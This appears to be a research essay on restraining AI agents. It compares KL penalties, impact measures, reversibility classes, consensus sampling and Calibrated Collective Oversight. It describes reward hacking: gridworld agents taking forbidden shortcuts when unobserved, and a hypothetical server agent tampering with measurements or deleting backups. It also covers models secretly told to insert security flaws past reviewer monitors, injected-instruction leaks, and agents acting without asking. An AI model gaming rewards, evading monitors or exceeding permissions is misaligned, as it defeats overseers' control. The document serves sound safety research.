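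The picture of a run that stops at random shows how this average relates to the occupancy measure. The stopping point is an outcome of the run so far, and a run reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$. The data-processing inequality therefore gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

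The right-hand side is the average divided by $1-\gamma$. All four simulators used $\gamma=0.99$, so the limit on the occupancy measure is 100 times the average.

A small average divergence is even more misleading over long runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same glucose simulator with runs of up to 5,760 steps. If the reference policy's doses are normally distributed and a new policy lowers each by a tenth of their standard deviation, the divergence is 0.005 nats per step. The discounted sum is only 0.5 nats, but the full sum over 5,760 steps is 28.8 nats, which is enough to make almost any particular outcome certain.

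Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on average action divergence can guarantee an improvement in every environment, if the designer fixes the type of divergence and its scaling in advance. In their example, the agent can stay in a good state or move to a bad one that it can never leave, and the proxy reward ranks these two states the wrong way round. Two other states, on which the rewards agree, keep the overall correlation positive. The reference policy leaves the good state with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and the new policy is twice as likely to leave. At a correlation of 0.5, their formulas give:

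| $\gamma$ | Loss of true reward | Average divergence per step (nats) | Discounted sum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.080 | 0.0038 | 0.038 |
| 0.99 | 0.083 | 0.00033 | 0.033 |
| 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.000032 | 0.032 |

As the horizon grows, the average falls towards zero while the damage stays the same. The proxy reward rises by as much as the true reward falls. A penalty on the average would need a strength of about 250 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 2,600 at $\gamma=0.999$ to cancel that gain, while a penalty on the sum would need about 2.5 at both. The example therefore does not count against penalising the sum, although limiting KL divergence still does not limit expected harm when the harm is heavy-tailed.

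Averaging can't fully explain the experimental results, because a stronger penalty makes up for a constant factor of 100, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried many strengths. In the pandemic simulator, doubling the strength of the KL penalty on actions from 0.003 to 0.006 raised the median true reward from −23.5 to −12.3, the reference policy's score. No stronger penalty did noticeably better. Strong penalties on actions thus kept the results near the reference policy's, roughly as the inequality predicts, but left no room for improvement.

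The inequality implies that the state divergence is small when the action divergence is small, but a large action divergence may leave the states almost unchanged. For example, a doctor could change every insulin dose and still keep the patient's glucose in the usual range. A penalty on action divergence discourages these changes as much as equally large ones that make the patient ill, whereas a penalty on state divergence mainly discourages the harmful ones.

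### The choice of state

For a model that only writes text, comparing states makes no difference to the KL divergence, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences at each token. The same would be true of an agent whose state included a complete record of its run, so comparing states helps only if the state leaves out how the agent got there.

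If the state of the company server is just its files, a new greeting in the report no longer adds to the divergence, but deleting the backups does. Comparing states alone is enough for the theorem as long as both rewards depend only on the state. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, comparing states this way also gives the agent a reason to repair damage, because restoring a lost file returns the server to a state that the reference policy often visits.

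But the comparison still fails to flag an agent that breaks a vase exactly as often as a person would have. It also gives the loss of a valuable file no more weight than an equally rare loss of a worthless one.

### The gridworld objection

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski argue in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that a penalty strong enough to stop a hack may also stop a large improvement. They tested this in four gridworlds with three policies each. The frozen policy, which served as the reference, learned in a version of the gridworld without the hack. The hacking policy learned from the proxy reward, and the good policy learned from the true reward. They used 1,000 runs to estimate how often each policy visited each state and action, then checked whether any penalty strength ranked the good policy above the other two.

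The table shows the percentage of the ten training seeds for which such a strength existed. The researchers turned the learned values into a softmax policy, which makes better actions smoothly more likely, and a near-greedy policy, which takes the best action except for 5% random exploration. They used the KL divergence and the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

| Gridworld | The hack | Softmax, both divergences | Near-greedy, chi-squared | Near-greedy, KL |
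|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | collect a false bonus while moving the box the wrong way | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | take a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | use a bucket that makes everything look watered | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | flip a switch that makes harmful rocks score highly | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a reference policy frees 10 GB on the server, a better policy frees 20 GB at a divergence of 2, and a hacking policy frees 40 GB at a divergence of 3. The better policy gains 10 GB over the reference policy for 2 units of divergence, so it scores higher only if the penalty is below 5 GB per unit. The hacking policy gains another 20 GB for 1 more unit, so the better policy scores higher than the hacking policy only if the penalty is above 20 GB per unit. No penalty strength therefore makes the better policy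 score highest of the three.

In general, when the hack earns more proxy reward than the good policy, a suitable strength exists only if the good policy gains more proxy reward per unit of divergence:

$$\frac{J_{\text{good}}-J_{\text{ref}}}{D_{\text{good}}}\;>\;\frac{J_{\text{hack}}-J_{\text{ref}}}{D_{\text{hack}}}$$

This condition involves only proxy returns, not the true reward, so a penalty on divergence cannot distinguish a large improvement from a hack that gains more proxy return per unit of divergence.

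Laidlaw and colleagues can reasonably reply that their theorem guarantees safety, not the best policy. With the penalty at the strength the theorem prescribes, any policy with a higher penalised score than the reference policy must also earn more true reward. A hack therefore cannot have a higher penalised score than the reference policy, provided it stays within the states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits. The good policy may also fail to score higher, in which case the agent stays close to the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues concede this possibility, and for every correlation between 0 and 1 they construct an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

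The test also ranked only three fixed policies. Training under the penalty might find a fourth that improves moderately without hacking. This may partly explain why Laidlaw and colleagues had such good results with tomatoes, but their reference policy was also much better. They trained it on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so a policy close to it could do much better. The frozen policy had never encountered the bucket in training and had to adapt to a changed game.

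The reply's weak point is the prescribed penalty strength, which depends on a correlation that nobody can measure without the true reward. In the traffic, glucose and tomato environments, the chi-squared penalty over states and actions did best at a strength of $0.2\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$, which the theorem prescribes for a correlation of 0.98. In the pandemic environment, it did best at $0.02\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$, which the theorem prescribes for a correlation of 0.9998. If the real correlations were lower, the theorem did not guarantee the best results in the table. Liu and colleagues instead chose the assumed correlation that gave the best worst-case return, with values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

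More information about the true reward can help where a better-tuned penalty cannot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have an evaluator compare runs from the reference policy with runs from the policy in training, then use its preferences to learn a correction to the proxy reward. They tested this method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments with three seeds each, and it did better than the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. They attribute this to reference policies too weak for any penalty on divergence to work well. Their method also matched or beat the other methods when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. The evaluator was a simulation based on the true reward, so it could notice every harm that reward included, whereas a person might miss some.

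## What a method combining the two would need

A KL penalty restrains unusual actions but uses no information about their effects, while an impact measure scores effects regardless of how unusual they are. A method that used both could catch more harms than either alone. The failures described so far suggest that it would need six things: a suitable description of outcomes, weights for what is at stake, a limit on the worst case, a reference policy that signals ignorance, a prediction of effects, and an account of risk over a whole deployment. Recent work on tool-using agents partly meets each requirement.

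### Describing outcomes

A greeting in a report can add more divergence than deleting every backup, so a combined method needs to describe outcomes in a way that ignores harmless rewording. Such descriptions already exist for tool calls. For each successful change, the test program in *Task Success Is Not Enough* records only the tool, the action, the object, the fields that changed and whether the change reaches anyone outside the organisation. It ignores what the agent writes to the user, so two agents that cancel the same meeting get the same description however they report it.

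That program also leaves out reading, which *Small agents should know what their tools do* covers by giving every tool one of four effects (pure computation, read, write or destructive) and a list of the resources it reads and writes. A call is destructive if nobody can undo its result, so sending an email counts as destructive even though it only adds a message to a mailbox.

The choice of variables can matter more than the method that uses them. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested planners that simulate each action and reject it if the predicted result breaks a safety rule. The score was the excess rate of unsafe outcomes, where 0 matches a planner that knows the true system and 1 matches one that assumes actions change nothing. In systems of ten variables, a causal model scored 0.25 when it used the variables mentioned in the rule and 0.68 when it had to learn its own. The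 best model without causal structure scored 0.31. These systems were synthetic, but the result suggests describing a server by its files, accounts and messages instead of relying on a network to learn suitable variables.

### Weighing what is at stake

The method also needs weights, so that rare but grave outcomes count. A list of deleted files, for example, does not show which one was the only copy of the accounts. One way to set the weights is by whether anyone can undo the change.

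*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4. R0 covers calls that only read. A call belongs in R1 if the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. This requires that the agent has a full record of that state and permission to write it back, and that no outsider has seen the change. R2 allows a small remaining difference that the user accepts. R4 includes sending content to outsiders and any call that the system does not recognise. By default, a person must approve every call from R2 upwards.

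This scheme can deal with password leaks, which incurred no penalty under attainable utility preservation (AUP) with the two auxiliary goals used earlier. Once an agent has read any data, a guard reclassifies as R4 any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which attackers had planted instructions for the agent. The guard would have required approval for all 29 harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a rule based only on whether a call reads or writes. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

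The classes are hard to assign. When Sufi reviewed 148 ratings with help from an AI, only 75 matched the originals, and 67 were higher. Reversibility also changes over time. In one test, restoring a file from a saved copy brought back the old text but erased a colleague's later work.

Reversibility and severity are also different properties. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates severity separately, starting with a fixed score for each tool and adjusting it for the scale of the call, such as the number of records involved. It then multiplies the adjusted score by the probability that the call is wrong. The result and the call's reversibility together determine whether the agent runs the call directly, checks it, tries it in a sandbox or asks for approval.

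In a simulation of 20-step tasks, 7.0% of tasks had a severe error under this method, compared with 14.8% when the agent directed the same amount of checking at the calls most likely to be wrong. A simpler rule that ranked calls by probability times severity did slightly better, at 5.8%, but sent 45% more actions to people for approval. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each kind of check works, so the figures compare ways of allocating checks and don't show how safe a real agent would be.

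### Limiting the worst case and signalling ignorance

A KL budget limits only the average log probability ratio, so a policy can stay within it while making a one-in-a-million disaster thousands of times more likely. A combined method should instead limit the largest probability ratio, as quantilizers do, or at least the tail of the ratio's distribution. It also needs a reference policy that signals when it is uncertain what to do, as the pessimistic imitator does by requesting help.

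Consensus sampling, the method of Kalai and colleagues, does both for single outputs. The probability that it gives no answer after $R$ rounds is

$$(1-Z)^R,\qquad Z=\sum_y \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)$$

where $p_{(1)}(y),\dots,p_{(s)}(y)$ are the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give output $y$. $Z$ measures how far the models agree. With four rounds, the method gives no answer 6% of the time if $Z$ is 0.5, and 96% of the time if $Z$ is 0.01. The method's limit on harmful outputs applies to each prompt separately, so leaks of information can still add up over repeated calls.

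An agent that stops for lack of agreement has to ask somebody, and current agents often fail to ask. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, models had instructions to ask about ambiguous requests, but in 38.8% of the runs with such requests they made a change without asking. A separate check for ambiguity may work better. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a tenth of the actions lacked information about what the user wanted. Asking a question whenever an ambiguity score was high reduced the share of tasks with a severe error from 19.1% to 8.4%.

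### Predicting effects before acting

To reject a deletion in advance, a method has to predict its effects. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) describes a model that predicts the next screen in Word, Excel or PowerPoint after a proposed action. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to predict delayed consequences as well, such as an audit becoming impossible because the agent deleted logs. Their system rejects actions with risky consequences, but it needs written safety policies that define which consequences are risky.

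Predictions are not yet reliable enough for long plans. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could predict how a change to a software service would alter its later responses. Four current models scored between 54% and 62% when they received the correct earlier responses, and between 23% and 33% when they did not. When they had to predict a whole sequence on their own, the first error usually came within three calls.

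A sandbox can replace some of these predictions. The agent could run its commands on a copy of the server, where a program could check which files had disappeared. But a copy can't show what a person will do after reading an email. The check should run automatically, because *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents tend not to consult a model of the world even when it would help.

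### Accounting over a whole deployment

Small risks accumulate over many runs, so a combined method has to limit risk over the whole deployment instead of per token or per run.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with a ledger for each task. The ledger added up the expected harm of every action that the agent ran directly and required further checks when the total would exceed a budget. If each entry is at least as large as the action's true expected harm, the total expected harm of these actions cannot exceed the budget.

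In the simulation, the entries were best estimates and too low for 54% of the actions. The ledger also raised the share of tasks with a severe error from 7.0% to 11.8% with the same amount of computation, because once it was full, the agent used its checks on low-risk actions late in the task. More cautious entries would restore the guarantee but fill the ledger even sooner.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

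*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* presents Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), a method for managing long-run risk. CCO tracks how often things go wrong and adjusts the strength of an impact penalty to keep that rate near a target.

At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U(s,a)$. One of them is a safe baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. Overseers $q_1,\dots,q_N$ then score every action, and the penalty is the total difference from their scores for the baseline:

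$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

In AUP, each $q_i$ is the optimal value for an auxiliary goal. CCO accepts any function that returns a number, such as a small language model's rating of a piece of code. One overseer could be the log probability of the action under a reference policy, which would combine both traditions in one penalty.

The agent takes the action with the highest $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$. Somebody then reports a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the program updates the strength:

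$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\eta$ the step size. Suppose that on the company server deleting backups has a utility of 3 and a penalty of 5, clearing caches has a utility of 1 and a penalty of 0.5, and doing nothing scores 0 on both. The agent prefers clearing caches to deleting backups once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.44. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.1$, each deletion raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and each harmless run lowers it by 0.005. Starting from $\lambda=0$, the agent deletes the backups in the first five runs. It then clears caches until $\lambda$ falls back below 0.44, when it deletes the backups again. In the long run it deletes them once in every 20 runs. So if harmful actions have the highest utility, the agent will take them as often as the target allows.

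The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After $t+1$ steps, the average loss is exactly $\alpha+(\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_0)/(\eta(t+1))$. Let $\bar\lambda$ be a strength at which the agent always chooses the baseline. If the baseline is harmless, $\lambda$ cannot rise more than one step above $\bar\lambda$, so

$$\frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{k=0}^{t}\ell_k\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

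On the server, $\bar\lambda$ is 2, and the bound after 1,000 runs is 7.1%. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it assumes that a harmless baseline is always available, that every other action has a positive penalty and that somebody observes each loss. If every overseer gives deleting backups the same score as doing nothing, no value of $\lambda$ will prevent the deletion. The effects of bounded delays in reporting losses and of random errors that average out to zero shrink over time, but the effect of a persistent error does not.

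The main experiment used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, it was secretly told to insert a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, along with four random files from the project. The least-effort patch was the baseline, and utility depended on effort. The last column of the table is a calculation of what a developer could achieve without overseers by using the thorough patch on a random share of problems and the baseline patch on the rest.

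| Target rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Problems solved | Solved by random choice at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

CCO came close to its targets, but solved only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points more problems than random choice would have. These results are good evidence that the controller works when it receives the true loss after each problem, but weak evidence that the reviewers could tell flawed patches from sound ones.

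The overseers may have helped more in text-based games that score players for ethical violations. In one game with a target violation rate of 10%, CCO reduced the rate from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. In a gridworld where the risk varied with the seasons, CCO earned a reward of 70 and AUP with a fixed penalty strength earned 62, at about the same violation rate.

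CCO controls an average, and the paper acknowledges that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The controller strengthens the penalty only after a loss, which is too late if the first loss destroys the company.

### A candidate objective

One way to combine the two traditions is to apply an impact penalty and a cap on probability ratios to the same description of outcomes. Let $o$ be the described outcome of a complete run, $r(o)$ its proxy reward and $w(o)$ the weight of what is lost compared with doing nothing. The policy should then solve

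$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(o)-\lambda\,w(o)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)}\le C\ \text{ for every } o$$

To find the optimum, we rank the outcomes by $r-\lambda w$. Starting from the top, we give each one $C$ times its reference probability until the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the server agent has four possible outcomes. Besides clearing caches and deleting backups, it can delete an archive that the inventory wrongly lists as a duplicate, or tamper with the program that measures free space and so earn a million points. With $C=10$ and $\lambda=1$, the best policies are:

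| Outcome | Reference policy | $r$ | $w$ | Cap only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears caches | 91% | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Deletes backups | 5% | 3 | 10 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Deletes the mislabelled archive | 4% | 2 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Tampers with the measurement | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% |

The penalty stops the agent from deleting backups, which the cap can't prevent because the reference policy does it too often. The cap keeps tampering rare, even though the reward for tampering far exceeds the penalty. A KL budget could not replace the cap here, because the combined policy's divergence over these outcomes is 0.67 nats, and a KL budget of that size would allow tampering in up to 6.6% of runs.

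Neither term protects the archive, because its weight is wrong and the reference policy deletes it often enough for a tenfold increase to matter. An error in predicting effects would also go uncorrected. If the model predicted that a command only cleared caches when it in fact deleted backups, both terms would count the command as harmless.

The cap also leaves the agent free to change anything that the description omits. So the agent can now open every report with a greeting, but if the description covers only files, it can also email passwords. A developer could reduce this risk by capping complete plans instead. The agent would draft ten plans with the reference policy, predict their outcomes and carry out the plan with the highest $r-\lambda w$. No plan would become more than ten times as likely, so a leak that the reference policy causes in 1% of runs could rise to at most 10%. But a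 greeting that appears in 0.1% of runs could rise to only 1%, and the mislabelled archive would still disappear in about 34% of runs.

Across 10,000 runs, the cap limits the expected number of tampering incidents to 0.1. As with quantilizers, summing over runs in this way fails if the harm comes from a combination of choices made in different runs.

### Does this bring value specification back?

The most serious objection is that outcome descriptions and weights specify values. Someone has to decide that backups matter and greetings don't, which impact measures and KL penalties were both supposed to make unnecessary. A designer who could write down the correct weights could put them in the reward. Tests of side effects already require this kind of specification, since *Task Success Is Not Enough* needed a list of authorised changes for every task.

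Defenders of a combined method can reply that coarse weights may be enough, since they only need to separate serious losses from trivial ones. In the server example, any weight above 2 for the backups makes clearing caches the better choice, so the designer's figure of 10 could be almost five times too high without changing the result. A designer can also reuse a tool's rating across many tasks, and the cap limits the damage from some remaining errors.

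Some evidence supports this reply. When Zhang and colleagues halved every severity estimate, the share of simulated tasks with a severe error rose from 7.0% to 18.8%, still below the 25.9% for a method that ignored severity and used the same amount of computation. Rough severity weights were therefore better than none, although their overall scale mattered a great deal.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker support. Its system scores a plan by the least reversible step and blocks the plan if the score is below 0.80. Across 58 combinations of weights for different kinds of loss, the effect on task reward stayed within 0.053 of its value in the main setting. But a change in weights affects a decision only if it moves a score across the threshold. In airline tasks, a version that blocked nearly every change did about as well as the full system, so the weights may have had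 little to do with the results. In retail tasks, the system blocked many returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately have wanted.

Coarse weights don't help with harms that nobody included. A designer can assign the highest weight to any call the system does not recognise, as Waghmare and Sufi do, but this would not have saved the mislabelled archive, which the system recognised but misjudged. Caution also takes up people's time. In their replay, the guard would have required approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, and people who receive that many requests may start approving them without reading them.
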